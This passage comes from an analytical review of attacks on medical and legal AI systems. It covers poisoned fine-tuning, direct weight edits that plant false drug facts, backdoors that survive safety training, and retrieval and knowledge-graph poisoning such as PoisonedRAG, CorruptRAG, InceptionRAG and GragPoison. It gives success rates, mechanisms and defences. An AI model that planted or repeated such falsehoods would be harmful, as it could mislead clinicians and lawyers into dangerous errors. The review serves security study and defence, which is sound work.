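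In the prompt attack, software between the user and the model adds hidden malicious instructions. Yang and colleagues used the harmful answers this produced as the poisoned training examples. They fine-tuned on 1,000 patients and tested on the other 200. The table gives the percentage of test patients for whom each model recommended the dangerous drug combination.

| Model | No attack | Hidden instructions | Fine-tuned on clean answers | Fine-tuned on poisoned answers |
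|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 61.2 | 0.5 | 60.2 |
| GPT-4 | 0.5 | 80.6 | 1.0 | 77.1 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 3.0 | 86.0 | 5.5 | 94.5 |
| Llama-2 7B | 1.5 | 96.5 | 1.5 | 91.0 |
| Llama-2 13B | 2.0 | 65.2 | 0.5 | 80.1 |
| Llama-2 70B | 1.5 | 82.6 | 1.0 | 80.6 |
| Vicuna 13B | 2.5 | 86.6 | 0.5 | 85.1 |
| PMC-Llama 13B | 2.5 | 11.4 | 1.5 | 74.1 |

Hidden instructions and poisoned fine-tuning worked about equally well on most models. The exception was PMC-Llama, the only model specialised in medicine. It resisted the hidden instructions because it was poor at following any instructions, but poisoned fine-tuning still worked on it, so its specialisation gave it no real protection.

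The other tasks followed the same pattern. GPT-4 recommended the vaccine for every patient before the attacks, for 4% with hidden instructions and for 2.5% after poisoned fine-tuning. GPT-4o recommended an MRI scan for 30% of patients before the attacks, and for 94% and 97% under the same two attacks. The vaccine results for Llama-2 70B are less informative, because it recommended the vaccine to only 8% of patients before any attack.

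All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and OpenAI and Meta have since released newer ones. In the study, Llama-3.3 was more susceptible than the older Llama-2 models, and GPT-4o was no more robust than the older GPT-4.

Yang and colleagues also varied the poisoned share of the training set, and harmful answers became more common as it rose. For CT scans and X-rays, the effect levelled off only when about 75% of the examples were poisoned. Differences in design may explain the apparent conflict with Souly and colleagues. Yang and colleagues kept the size of the training set fixed, so the number and the share of poisoned examples rose together. Their attack also used no trigger phrase. Clean and poisoned examples gave opposite answers to the same kind of question, so each clean example counteracted the attack.

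The fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o kept most of their general medical ability. On MedQA, the model with poisoned drug advice scored 80.2% and its clean counterpart 80.8%. On PubMedQA, a test based on research abstracts, the same pair scored 61.2% and 67.7%, a wider gap than chance would usually produce. Yang and colleagues call such differences negligible, which slightly understates the PubMedQA gap. A hospital could not use this gap to detect the poisoning, because it would have no clean version of the model for comparison.

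### Editing the weights directly

An attacker who has the model file can plant a false fact without any training data. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) changed single facts by rewriting one matrix, which held about 1.1% of the model's weights.

The method relies on a finding about where models store facts. Part of each layer turns the text so far into a list of numbers called a key, *k*, and a matrix *W* turns that key into a value, *v* = *Wk*, which influences the next words. For a sentence about what insulin treats, the value makes "hyperglycemia", or high blood sugar, more likely. The attacker searches for a different value, *v*′, that makes a false ending such as "hypoglycemia", or low blood sugar, more likely. They then replace *W* with

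*W*′ = *W* + (*v*′ − *Wk*)(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*)

where *C* is the covariance matrix of the keys, a record of how they vary together. Multiplying both sides by *k* cancels the fraction and gives *W*′*k* = *v*′, so the model now produces the false value for insulin. For any other key *m*, the value changes in proportion to (*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*m*, which is close to zero if *m* has little in common with *k*. The edit therefore leaves most other knowledge alone.

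Han and colleagues tested 1,025 false biomedical statements on four models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, including Meditron, a medical version of Llama-2. GPT-4o wrote the test material. A doctor checked 50 entries and found 47 consistent with the intended false statement. Editing a model made the false ending much more likely and the correct one less likely, even when the team reworded the question. The falsehood also spread to related text. One model, taught that the blood-pressure drug nitroprusside treats high blood sugar, repeated the claim when asked about the drug in other contexts.

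Perplexity on ordinary text stayed the same, so a general test of language ability would not reveal the edit. Han and colleagues also found that editing planted the falsehood more reliably than fine-tuning the same part of the model on the false statements, and disturbed unrelated answers less.

Han and colleagues appear to have tested the 1,025 statements one at a time and averaged the results, so their study doesn't show that a single model can hold a thousand false facts without other damage. In a separate test on questions from the US medical licensing exam, the edited Llama-3 answered 36% of the questions differently from the original model, though not necessarily in the way an attacker would want. Han and colleagues also caution that their results may not apply to models with more than 10 billion parameters.

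Malicious edits can reach hospitals through the open models they obtain. Research groups download a model, fine-tune it and upload their version for others, so an edit can spread to everyone who uses a later version. Das, Tariq and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, applied both editing and poisoned fine-tuning to BioGPT, a small biomedical model that they had adapted with 65,000 breast-cancer notes from the Mayo Clinic. They report that they succeeded in manipulating the model's answers. In one example, the poisoned model names mesna, a drug that protects the bladder during chemotherapy, as a treatment for pain.

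### Where training data comes from

Choosing sources carefully is the most direct defence against poisoned web text, but none of these experiments measured how much harm it prevents. Alber and colleagues' ratings support keeping PubMed and being wary of web crawls, but the ratings are judgements and some are questionable. Alber and colleagues class Wikipedia as stable because its editors usually remove vandalism. However, Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker who timed edits to coincide with data collection could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. That would be about 0.27% of one common training dataset, 270 times the share that did measurable harm in the vaccine experiment.

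None of these teams attacked a legal model. Their methods would probably work on one because they do not depend on medical content, but an attacker would have to plant text in different sources. Court opinions are hard to forge because they come from official bodies. However, a web crawl also collects blogs, forum answers and firms' marketing pages that explain the law. A law firm that fine-tunes a model on its own past work would have to trust everyone who can add to that archive.

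### Checking and repairing the weights

A hospital can check whether someone has altered a published model by comparing hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. Han and colleagues propose that model publishers post the hash of the original weights, but they have not tested such a system at scale. Comparing hashes can detect edits made after publication but not poisoned training data, and legitimate fine-tuning also changes the hash.

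Poisoning may be detectable from a model's weights. Developers often fine-tune a large model by training small additional matrices, called LoRA adapters, and leaving the original weights unchanged. Yang and colleagues found that the largest values in Llama-3.3's adapters tended to be bigger when more of the training set was poisoned. They compared only 0%, 50% and 100% poisoned data, so the difference might be too small to detect after an attack that poisons a few hundred examples among many thousands. As they point out, someone without a clean version of the model for comparison also cannot tell what size is normal.

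One attempt to undo the attack shrank the adapter weights by replacing each weight *x* with *x*(1 − *αe*⁻ˣ). For small weights this is a reduction of about *α*, which was at most 1.6%. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 72% for unnecessary X-rays, but it fell less for the tasks most susceptible to the attack.

Rewording each question before it reached the model lowered the average success rate of poisoned fine-tuning by about 43% for GPT-4o and about 17% for Llama-3.3. Yang and colleagues then tried an adaptive attack, in which the poisoned training examples included reworded questions. Against this attack, rewording lowered the success rate by only about 10% for GPT-4o and did not protect Llama-3.3.

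### Training again on clean data

Further training on clean text weakens some backdoors. When Souly and colleagues continued Pythia's pre-training without poison, the language-switching backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it. In one test, they put poison in 5 of about 143,000 training batches, and the backdoor still sometimes worked after almost 1,000 further clean batches.

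The later training that turns a model into an assistant may remove backdoors planted in pre-training. It did so in Souly and colleagues' tests, but they warn against relying on this because their models were small and they used only supervised fine-tuning. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic had earlier found that backdoors could survive such training, particularly in larger models that reason in a hidden scratchpad before answering. However, they had planted those backdoors by fine-tuning rather than in pre-training.

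False facts seem harder to remove. Alber and colleagues fine-tuned a poisoned 4-billion-parameter model with ten passes through 16,407 medical questions and answers, and found no significant fall in harmful answers. This may be because general medical questions seldom address the falsehoods the attacker planted. Telling a poisoned model to follow the best medical evidence, or giving it PubMed abstracts, produced no significant improvement either, though the researchers note that a model trained to follow instructions might make better use of both. Their proposed defence screens the model's answers against a medical knowledge graph without changing its weights.

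## Poisoned documents in the text a system retrieves

Poisoning a RAG system's corpus requires no training, and a planted document can take effect as soon as the system indexes it.

### The two conditions for a planted text

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedRAG*, treat the attack as an optimisation problem. The attacker chooses *M* target questions *Q*₁ to *Q*ₘ and a false answer *R*ᵢ for each. They then look for a set *G* of texts to add to the corpus *D* that gives the largest value of

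(1/*M*) Σ *I*[LLM(*Q*ᵢ, *E*(*Q*ᵢ, *D* ∪ *G*)) = *R*ᵢ]

Here *E*(*Q*ᵢ, *D* ∪ *G*) is the set of *k* passages that the retriever ranks highest for *Q*ᵢ in the poisoned corpus. *I* equals 1 if the model gives the false answer and 0 if it doesn't, so the whole expression is the attack success rate.

The attacker in this study cannot read the corpus or query the model, so cannot solve the problem directly. Zou and colleagues replaced it with two conditions for each planted text. The text must rank among the top *k* passages for the target question (the retrieval condition), and a model that reads only this text must give the chosen answer (the generation condition).

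The researchers used a separate part of the text to meet each condition. For the generation condition, GPT-4 wrote a passage of about 30 words supporting the false answer. The researchers tested the passage by having a model answer the question from it alone, and getting one that worked took between one and three attempts on average. For the retrieval condition, the black-box version of the attack puts the target question in front of the passage, because no other text is as similar to the question. The white-box version optimises this part using the retriever's parameters.

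Results on Natural Questions, a public set of questions that people typed into a search engine, show why a planted text needs both parts.

| Planted text | Share of retrieved passages that were planted | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 100% | 3% |
| False passage only | 48% | 69% |
| Question and false passage | 96% | 97% |

The experiments used three corpora. Natural Questions had 2,681,468 passages from Wikipedia, HotpotQA had 5,233,329 from the same source, and MS-MARCO had 8,841,823 from web pages. HotpotQA's questions require facts from more than one passage. For each corpus, the team attacked 100 questions that had one short factual answer. They planted five texts for each question, and the system retrieved five passages per question. Without an attack, the default system answered 70% to 83% of the questions correctly.

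The black-box attack succeeded against Google's PaLM 2 on 97% of the targets from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS-MARCO. Across all eight models, the rates ranged from 88% to 99%. The white-box attack, which uses the retriever's parameters, did little better than the black-box attack and in some tests did worse. The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMA-2 and Vicuna, all date from 2023 or earlier, and their developers have since replaced most of them.

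These rates depend heavily on having five planted texts for the five places in the prompt. The model saw almost nothing except the attacker's material, so there was little to contradict it. When the system retrieved 50 passages for HotpotQA questions, about a tenth of them planted, the success rate fell to 41%. The scoring was also slightly generous, because it counted any answer that contained the false one as a string of text. When the researchers read GPT-4's answers on Natural Questions, the rate dropped from 97% to 92%.

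Corpus size gave little protection. In a chatbot built on 21 million Wikipedia passages, five planted texts per question still produced success rates of 94% to 100%. Self-RAG and CRAG, two more elaborate designs that assess the retrieved passages before or while answering, didn't help much either. The attack succeeded on 73% to 87% of questions against them, probably because the planted texts were relevant to the question. It was less reliable against an agent that wrote its own searches and could run several in a row, succeeding 52% to 72% of the time.

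Planted texts seldom affect questions the attacker did not target. Across 1,000 such questions, the system retrieved a planted text for 0.3% in the black-box setting, and no answers changed. A hospital that checks its assistant with a general set of test questions would therefore probably find nothing wrong.

### Planted documents in medical and legal corpora

Xian and colleagues tested the retrieval condition on medical questions rather than the general-knowledge questions Zou and colleagues used. Xian and colleagues' planted documents also consisted of a question followed by the attacker's content. Their 225 combinations included five sets of questions and five kinds of planted content. Two kinds were an invented person's contact details and an invented diagnosis, and the other three were false passages written for general-knowledge questions, on subjects such as a Dutch national holiday.

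Most of this content had nothing to do with the medical questions, so it did not help the planted documents rank higher and probably would not have changed the model's answers. Similarly, Zou and colleagues' question-only texts reached the prompt every time but almost never worked.

Planted documents that reached the top two results usually came first. Counting only first-place results lowered the minimum success rate from 58% to 56%. The rates varied more between question sets, as the table shows. Each range covers all the retrievers and kinds of content. The last two columns cover only the textbook corpus, on which the team tested reworded questions.

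| Question set | Average length in tokens | Top-two rate, all corpora | Textbooks, exact question | Textbooks, reworded question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 177 | 95–100% | 97–100% | 86–98% |
| MMLU-Med | 63 | 69–95% | 75–95% | 52–85% |
| MedMCQA | 26 | 61–92% | 63–92% | not reported |
| PubMedQA | 24 | 71–99% | 80–99% | 80–98% |
| BioASQ | 17 | 58–99% | 60–99% | not reported |

Question length does not explain the attack's success on PubMedQA. Xian and colleagues suggest that PubMedQA questions are much longer than the others, so the added content changes their meaning less, but by their own figures these questions average only 24 tokens. With the biomedical retriever, the attack also did better on PubMedQA than on the longer MMLU-Med questions. Length may explain the results for MedQA, whose questions describe a whole patient.

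They describe the effect of rewording as slight, which is true of MedQA but not of MMLU-Med. With the biomedical retriever, the average rate on MMLU-Med fell from 82% to 65%. On PubMedQA with the general-text retriever, it rose from 82% to 97%, and the study does not explain why. The reworded test omitted the two question sets on which the attack had been least effective against the general-text retriever. Zou and colleagues also reworded their questions, but measured answers instead of rankings. Their attack success rates fell by 6 to 12 percentage points, to between 79% and 93%.

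The legal test used questions about Australian court decisions, such as how a particular case clarified the grounds for a search without a warrant. It covered two retrievers and five kinds of planted content, two of them invented legal texts. The invented legal texts reached the top two results for 81% to 92% of the questions, about as often as the irrelevant content. Such questions name the case and the disputed point. An opponent in litigation knows both, so they could predict the wording of a question about the dispute better than a stranger could.

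### Why a planted document ranks so high

Xian and colleagues explain the high rankings by the geometry of embeddings. Let *f*(*q*) be the embedding of a question and *q* ⊕ *p* the document made by adding a text *p* to the end of it. They observed that if the question and the added text have little in common, then

*f*(*q* ⊕ *p*) ≈ *f*(*q*) + *v*, where *f*(*q*)ᵀ*v* ≈ 0

The second part means that the shift *v* is at right angles to the question's own embedding. The retriever's score for the planted document is then

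*f*(*q*)ᵀ*f*(*q* ⊕ *p*) ≈ *f*(*q*)ᵀ*f*(*q*) + *f*(*q*)ᵀ*v* ≈ *f*(*q*)ᵀ*f*(*q*)

which is the score that the question would get if it were itself a document in the corpus. The added text moves the embedding, but in a direction that the score ignores.

Suppose the pharmacist's question about warfarin and ibuprofen has the embedding (2, 1, 0), and the attacker's text shifts it by (−1, 2, 1). The shift is at right angles to the embedding because 2 × (−1) + 1 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 0.

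| Text | Embedding | Score against the question |
|---|---|---|
| The question itself | (2, 1, 0) | 4 + 1 + 0 = 5 |
| Question plus the attacker's text | (1, 3, 1) | 2 + 3 + 0 = 5 |
| Ordinary passage on the two drugs | (0.4, 0.4, 1.6) | 0.8 + 0.4 + 0 = 1.2 |

The planted document scores more than four times as high as the genuine passage, even though the attacker's text moved the document's embedding by more than the length of the question's embedding.

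The ordinary passage's low score in this example is realistic. Xian and colleagues compared medical questions with their five best matches in the textbooks. With the general-text retriever, these passages scored 15% to 28% of what the question scored against itself, and their vectors were at an angle of about 70° to the question's. With the biomedical retriever, they scored 45% to 69%. Passages probably score lower than the question itself partly because they contain much that the question doesn't mention, such as doses, mechanisms and exceptions.

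Some systems rank passages by cosine similarity, which divides the inner product by the lengths of the two embeddings. Under this measure, a sideways shift lowers the planted document's score because it makes the document's embedding longer. In the example, the planted document still outranks the ordinary passage, 0.67 to 0.32. In Zou and colleagues' experiments, the black-box attack succeeded slightly more often with cosine similarity than with the plain inner product.

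The right-angle pattern is an empirical observation about two of the retrievers, the general-text and the biomedical one, and it doesn't account for all the results. The general-text retriever put planted documents in the top two for only about 60% of BioASQ questions. If the pattern always held, a planted document would almost always outrank passages that score a quarter as much. Xian and colleagues checked the pattern on MedQA questions and found that added text changed the score by less than 5%. MedQA has the longest questions, so added text is least likely to dominate the embedding there. For a question of 17 tokens, the attacker's content probably dominates the embedding more often and pulls it away from the question. The team also used the geometry to build a detector for planted documents.

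### One document instead of five

Five texts that all begin with the same question and support the same false answer are easy to notice, and the attacker has to get all of them into the corpus. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, reduced the number to one with an attack called CorruptRAG. The planted text has to compete with genuine passages that give the correct answer, so it describes that answer as outdated and the false one as confirmed by recent evidence. In a second version, a language model rewrites this contrast as a more natural statement of fact. This is meant to affect related questions too.

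They tested 100 questions from each of the three sets that Zou and colleagues used, with five retrieved passages and one planted text per question. The table gives the range across four OpenAI models: GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

| Attack, with one text per question | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 52–69% | 60–83% | 55–69% |
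| Injected instruction to give the false answer | 67–85% | 78–95% | 64–87% |
| CorruptRAG, both versions | 85–97% | 84–98% | 85–96% |

CorruptRAG was about as successful when the system retrieved 30 passages as when it retrieved five, whereas a single PoisonedRAG text would be heavily outnumbered among 30. CorruptRAG could work particularly well in medicine and law, because guidelines and precedents do go out of date. A model that ignored every passage announcing a change would miss real drug warnings and news of overruled cases.

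*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns the same idea into a short story. The poisoned document states the accepted answer, describes invented events that overturned it, and attributes the new answer to several institutions. With one such document per question, the attack succeeded in 86% to 91% of cases on Natural Questions, 74% to 80% on HotpotQA and 61% to 63% on MS-MARCO. The models were small (4 to 8 billion parameters) and came from the Llama 3 and Qwen families.

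The higher figures come from very small corpora. For Natural Questions, the team indexed 115 to 127 genuine passages and added 100 planted ones, so the attacker had written nearly half the collection. On MS-MARCO, with 9,139 genuine passages, a planted document reached the top five for only 66% of the questions. The attack succeeded on almost as many questions, so retrieval was probably the main obstacle. PoisonedRAG texts, which contain the question word for word, reached the top five for 88% of the MS-MARCO questions but misled the models less often. An attacker who wants a more natural document may therefore have to accept a lower ranking.

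Lu and colleagues also ran the older attacks in their own set-up. The simpler version of CorruptRAG succeeded in 28% to 58% of cases and the rewritten version in 55% to 77%, well below the rates its designers reported. The studies differed in several ways, including the models, the retriever and how they judged success. Comparing attacks within Lu and colleagues' study is also imperfect, because the attacks may not have faced the same questions and each ran only once. A hospital should not expect a published success rate to hold for its own system, even roughly.

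### Claims divided among several documents

A reviewer can still catch a single false document by reading it. *InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the designers of CorruptRAG) describes an attack that never states the false answer to the target question. In the paper's example, the attacker wants the system to answer that Argentina won the 2018 World Cup, which France won. One document says that Argentina won the 2016 Olympic tournament. Another says that the same team won both that tournament and the 2018 World Cup. Neither document names the winner of the World Cup, but a model that reads them together can deduce the false answer.

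The experiments used general-knowledge questions, but a legal file would also suit such an attack. For example, one letter could give a false date for the signing of a supplementary agreement, and another could mention that the parties signed it on the same day as the main contract. Together, the letters would imply a false date for the main contract, but a lawyer checking the documents that give its date might find neither letter.

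InceptionRAG adds a short ending to each of two documents to make the document look authoritative or encourage the model to connect the two. The attacker chooses these endings by submitting the question and both documents to the target system and observing its answers. This requires more access than PoisonedRAG, whose attacker never queries the system, or CorruptRAG, whose attacker needs only the correct answer, which one ordinary query could supply. A patient using a hospital's public chatbot might have enough access for InceptionRAG, but an opponent in litigation normally would not.

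The team planted two documents per question in a system that retrieved ten passages, so genuine passages outnumbered planted ones four to one. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the attack succeeded on 88.0% of Natural Questions targets and 90.3% of HotpotQA targets. It also got past most of the study's filters more often than earlier attacks did.

*Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and Praça, 2026) describes an attack that divides a false claim among five documents, each of which nudges the reader towards the false answer in a different way. One emphasises details that make the false answer seem plausible, another blurs the distinction between it and the true answer, and another treats it as accepted background. By default, only about 19 to 29 words in a 120-word paragraph serve the attack, and none of the documents mentions the correct answer.

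They tested 108 configurations: two question sets, three retrievers, three numbers of retrieved passages, three arrangements of databases and two models, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The attack worked by combining weak signals from several planted documents, none of which dominated. Retrieving more passages made these documents more likely to appear together, but it also weakens PoisonedRAG, so the person who configures a system has to weigh one attack against the other. Poisoning a second database also helped the attacker, while a better retriever and more varied clean sources reduced the effect.

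Pereira and colleagues report that their documents look less suspicious than directly poisoned ones, according to a score they designed themselves. A sentence gets up to 100 points for suspiciousness, including 45 for stating the false claim and further points for instructions, claims of authority and repeated keywords. An attack designed to avoid these features is bound to get a low score. A test with human reviewers who didn't know which documents were planted would be better evidence that people overlook the planted ones.

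### Whether stronger reasoning helps

A model that compares its sources before it answers might notice that one passage contradicts the rest. The CorruptRAG experiments offer limited support for this. GPT-4o gave the false answer less often than the smaller GPT-4o-mini in every test of CorruptRAG and of black-box PoisonedRAG, by 7 to 17 percentage points. But GPT-4-turbo, also larger than GPT-4o-mini, was nearly as susceptible to CorruptRAG. None of these is a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before answering, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about such models.

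InceptionRAG exploits a model's ability to combine facts, and its designers argue that better reasoning makes a model more vulnerable to it. In their tests on models from 7 billion to about 1 trillion parameters, the larger ones were misled more often. The attack's success rates ranged from 80% to 87.6% on Grok-4-Fast-Reasoning, a reasoning model from xAI, and the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo. The other models tested were Qwen-3.5-plus, Qwen-3-8b, Mistral-7B, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B.

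The results for Grok-4-Fast-Reasoning are good evidence that reasoning does not by itself protect a system against a divided claim. They are weaker evidence that reasoning increases the risk, because larger models differ from smaller ones in many ways besides reasoning, such as how closely they follow the text in the prompt. The attack also succeeded at least 80% of the time against GPT-3.5-Turbo, which predates reasoning models. A clearer test would compare the same model with and without extended reasoning, on both a plainly false document and a divided claim.

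### Documents that stop the system from answering

A planted document can also attack availability. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, call this jamming, and the planted texts blocker documents. Pereira and colleagues describe the effect as a system that abstains or fails to answer the target question. The retrieval condition is the same as for a false answer, because the blocker must still reach the prompt, but the generation condition is now that the model declines to answer instead of giving a particular answer.

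For a single question about warfarin, a refusal is usually less dangerous than false reassurance, because the pharmacist knows the answer is missing and can look elsewhere. But a refusal may arouse less suspicion, because RAG systems often decline to answer when their corpus doesn't cover a subject, and staff could easily mistake a blocked answer for a gap in the collection. In a legal file, a blocker could conceal a damaging letter. If the assistant says it can't determine when the parties signed a contract, a lawyer short of time may conclude that the file doesn't contain the date.

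Most of the success rates in these studies count only answers that contain the attacker's chosen falsehood, so they would not measure an attack that makes the system refuse to answer. Pereira and colleagues recorded refusals separately from correct and manipulated answers. A hospital or law firm testing its own system would need to do the same and compare the refusal rate with the rate on a clean corpus.

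## Poisoned text in systems that build their own knowledge graph

GraphRAG turns its documents into a graph before it searches them, so a planted passage can affect an answer only if its content ends up in the graph and is then retrieved. Liang and colleagues found that this partly protects the system from ordinary poisoning.

### Ordinary poisoning against a graph

The team used black-box PoisonedRAG, which puts the target question in front of a short false passage, and planted five texts of up to 30 tokens for each question. They attacked plain RAG, Microsoft's GraphRAG, and LightRAG, a lighter system that retrieves both text chunks and parts of an extracted graph. Each of the four question sets had about 300 questions, and most questions needed two linked facts. For the medical set, the team took diseases, symptoms and drugs from Hetionet, a public medical knowledge graph, and used templates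 to turn them into sentences. The table gives the percentage of questions that each system answered wrongly under attack.

| Question set | Plain RAG | GraphRAG | LightRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 69.5 | 58.9 | 56.8 |
| Cyber-security | 97.4 | 68.4 | 63.2 |
| MuSiQue (general knowledge) | 88.4 | 57.6 | 59.6 |
| Geography | 71.6 | 59.3 | 61.9 |

Liang and colleagues give two causes. First, the indexing model may leave a planted claim out of the graph, and if it reads the planted and genuine text together, it tends to write a description that agrees with the genuine text. Second, retrieval favours relations whose entities have many other connections. A false passage that names an obscure drug gives that drug one connection, while the drugs in the genuine passages may have many. Both explanations fit the system's design, but the team did not measure how much each contributes.

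The comparison may exaggerate the benefit of the graph. The team counted any wrong answer as a success for the attacker and wrote the questions by following paths through GraphRAG's own graph. Plain RAG is worse at linking facts, so it would probably have got more of these questions wrong even without an attack. However, in *KEPo*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) counted only answers that supported the attacker's chosen falsehood and found an even larger gap. On questions about cancer guidelines, PoisonedRAG succeeded 72.2% of the time against plain RAG, but 15.2% against GraphRAG with local retrieval and 10.4% with global retrieval.

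### How GragPoison exploits shared relations

Liang and colleagues designed the GragPoison attack for systems that build their own knowledge graph. The attacker plants a false relation on which several answers depend, rather than a separate false answer to each question.

A small medical graph shows the effect. Suppose it contains these five true relations:

- (warfarin, broken down by, CYP2C9), where CYP2C9 is a liver enzyme
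- (fluconazole, blocks, CYP2C9)
- (amiodarone, blocks, CYP2C9)
- (terbinafine, blocks, CYP2D6), where CYP2D6 is another liver enzyme
- (quinidine, blocks, CYP2D6)

If a drug blocks the enzyme that breaks down warfarin, more warfarin stays in the blood and bleeding becomes more likely. Suppose a pharmacist asks which antifungal and which heart-rhythm drug could do this. If an attacker adds one false relation to the knowledge graph, (warfarin, broken down by, CYP2D6), both answers change.

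| Question | Answer from the clean graph | Answer through the false relation |
|---|---|---|
| Which antifungal blocks the enzyme that breaks down warfarin? | Fluconazole | Terbinafine |
| Which heart-rhythm drug blocks it? | Amiodarone | Quinidine |

The attacker did not write about any of the four drugs in the answers. The graph's information about terbinafine and quinidine is correct, so a pharmacist who checked only the last step of either answer would find no error.

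To find such a relation without seeing the graph, the attacker uses a language model to break each target question into steps and infer which relations the question needs. The attacker wants a small set of relations that includes at least one needed by each target question. GragPoison builds this set by repeatedly choosing the relation needed by the most target questions not yet covered.

It then replaces each chosen relation *r* = (*u*, *v*) with a competitor *r*\* = (*u*, *v*\*), where *v*\* is an entity of the same type as *v*. In the example, *u* is warfarin, *v* is CYP2C9 and *v*\* is CYP2D6. The planted text keeps the wording of the true relation because questions that depend on the relation tend to resemble that wording. The model might detect the conflict between the two descriptions, so the text also states that the old relation no longer holds and gives a date and a reason for the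 change.

Connections between entities kept ordinary planted text out, but the last step uses them to raise the false relation's rank. GraphRAG puts relations first if both entities match the question, then orders them by how many connections those entities have. In the small graph, CYP2C9 has three connections, and so does CYP2D6 once the false relation is in place. By default, GragPoison invents links from five supporting entities to both *u* and *v*\*, which would give CYP2D6 eight connections. The extra links also put more matching entities into the same community, so that community's summary is more likely to reach the prompt.

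### Success rates and the amount of text

The next table compares the two attacks on GraphRAG when GPT-4o writes the planted text. Token counts are the average number of planted tokens per target question.

| Question set | PoisonedRAG success | GragPoison success | PoisonedRAG tokens | GragPoison tokens | Reduction in text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 58.9% | 75.8% | 164.8 | 133.0 | 19% |
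| Cyber-security | 68.4% | 96.4% | 138.4 | 116.5 | 16% |
| MuSiQue | 57.6% | 89.2% | 148.3 | 122.3 | 18% |
| Geography | 59.3% | 76.1% | 154.2 | 104.7 | 32% |

These rates are close to the rates for ordinary poisoning of plain RAG, so an attacker who knows the target uses a graph can cancel the graph's protection. GragPoison did about as well on LightRAG, where it succeeded on 78.6% of the medical questions. The medical set had the lowest success rate on GraphRAG, which is evidence against the idea that medical content is easier to poison.

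With GPT-4o, GragPoison needed 16% to 32% less poisoning text than PoisonedRAG. When the small open model Llama 3.1 8B wrote the text, the reduction was 37% to 58%, but the success rate fell to 73% on the medical questions and 59% on geography. No question set reached the "68% less" stated in the paper's introduction. The abstract says "less than 68% poisoning text", which, if it means less than 68% as much text, fits all four sets with Llama but only geography with GPT-4o. Any reduction depends on the target questions sharing relations. With GPT-4o, each poisoned relation served between 2.3 and 3.4 questions on average.

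In these tests, any wrong answer counted as a success. To get a particular wrong answer, the attacker makes that answer one of the supporting entities. This version succeeded on 73.8% of medical and 95.0% of cyber-security questions, but it needed more text than PoisonedRAG on MuSiQue and geography questions.

The supporting relations mattered most. Increasing them from none to three improved the success rate by 40% to 60%, and increasing them from five to ten added about 1%. Leaving out the claim that the change was recent lowered the success rate by 18.3 percentage points on average, but by only 4.9 points on the medical questions. On those questions, leaving out either the denial of the old fact or the reason for the change lowered it by 10.7 points.

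Five supporting relations may have worked so well because the graphs were sparse. The medical graph had 2,295 entities and 1,683 relations, or about 1.5 connections per entity. In a graph built from a large medical library, an enzyme such as CYP2C9 would have dozens of connections, and an attacker would have to plant much more text to exceed that number. When Liang and colleagues varied the graph size on MuSiQue, the success rate fell only from 92.5% with a quarter of the corpus to 89.2% with all of it, but even the full graph had fewer than 2,000 entities.

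### A stricter test on building regulations

A later experiment on a larger graph produced much lower rates. For the master's thesis *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, He (2026) built a LightRAG index from official guidance on UK building regulations. The index had 12,113 entities and 22,751 relations, and a 2026 DeepSeek model wrote the answers. Most of the 150 questions asked for a value, such as the minimum width of an escape stair. This material is closer to a law firm's than the other studies' material is, because a single number can have legal force and amendments sometimes change it.

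The thesis compared a text attack in the style of PoisonedRAG with a graph attack adapted from GragPoison, each allowed five planted passages per question. An attack counted as successful only if, in at least two of three runs, the answer omitted the correct value, gave the attacker's value and was not a refusal. The graph attack succeeded on 22 of the 150 questions (15%) and the text attack on 33 (22%), although before running any attack He had registered the prediction that the graph attack would do better.

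Part of the difference from the earlier rates comes from the scoring. Under the text attack, about 60% of answers lacked the correct value, which is much closer to the rates Liang and colleagues got by counting every wrong answer. LightRAG also passes original text chunks to the model, so a planted passage can reach the prompt even if the extraction step misses it. The adapted graph attack used claims that a rule did not apply instead of claims that a newer rule had replaced it, so it lacked the component that, leaving aside the supporting relations, had contributed most to GragPoison's average success. The thesis suggests that rates of 75% to 96% may not carry over to a dense graph, a newer model and a strict definition of success, but given these differences in the attack and the system, it doesn't establish that the full GragPoison attack is weaker than ordinary poisoning.

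### Changing a few words in existing text

PoisonedRAG and GragPoison both add text. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can only edit existing text, such as someone who makes small changes to a Wikipedia article. The paper presents one attack designed to change the answer to a chosen question and another designed to damage the whole graph.

The targeted attack starts from an entity in the question and looks for the community in which a small edit would have the most effect. It scores each community that contains the entity as

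*V* = (1 + *D*)(1 + *C*) / log(1 + *L*)

where *D* measures how many connections the entity has within the community, *C* measures how often it lies on the shortest path between other entities, and *L* is the length of the community's summary. A well-connected entity in a community with a short summary scores highest, because the edit then affects more of what the model will read. The attacker next takes the entity's immediate neighbours and finds the chunks of text from which they came. They rank these chunks by importance in the graph (half of the score), similarity to the question (30%) and emotional tone (20%), and have a language model subtly rewrite the best ones. Rewriting one chunk misled the system on 55.8% of questions, two on 81.3% and three on 91.2%.

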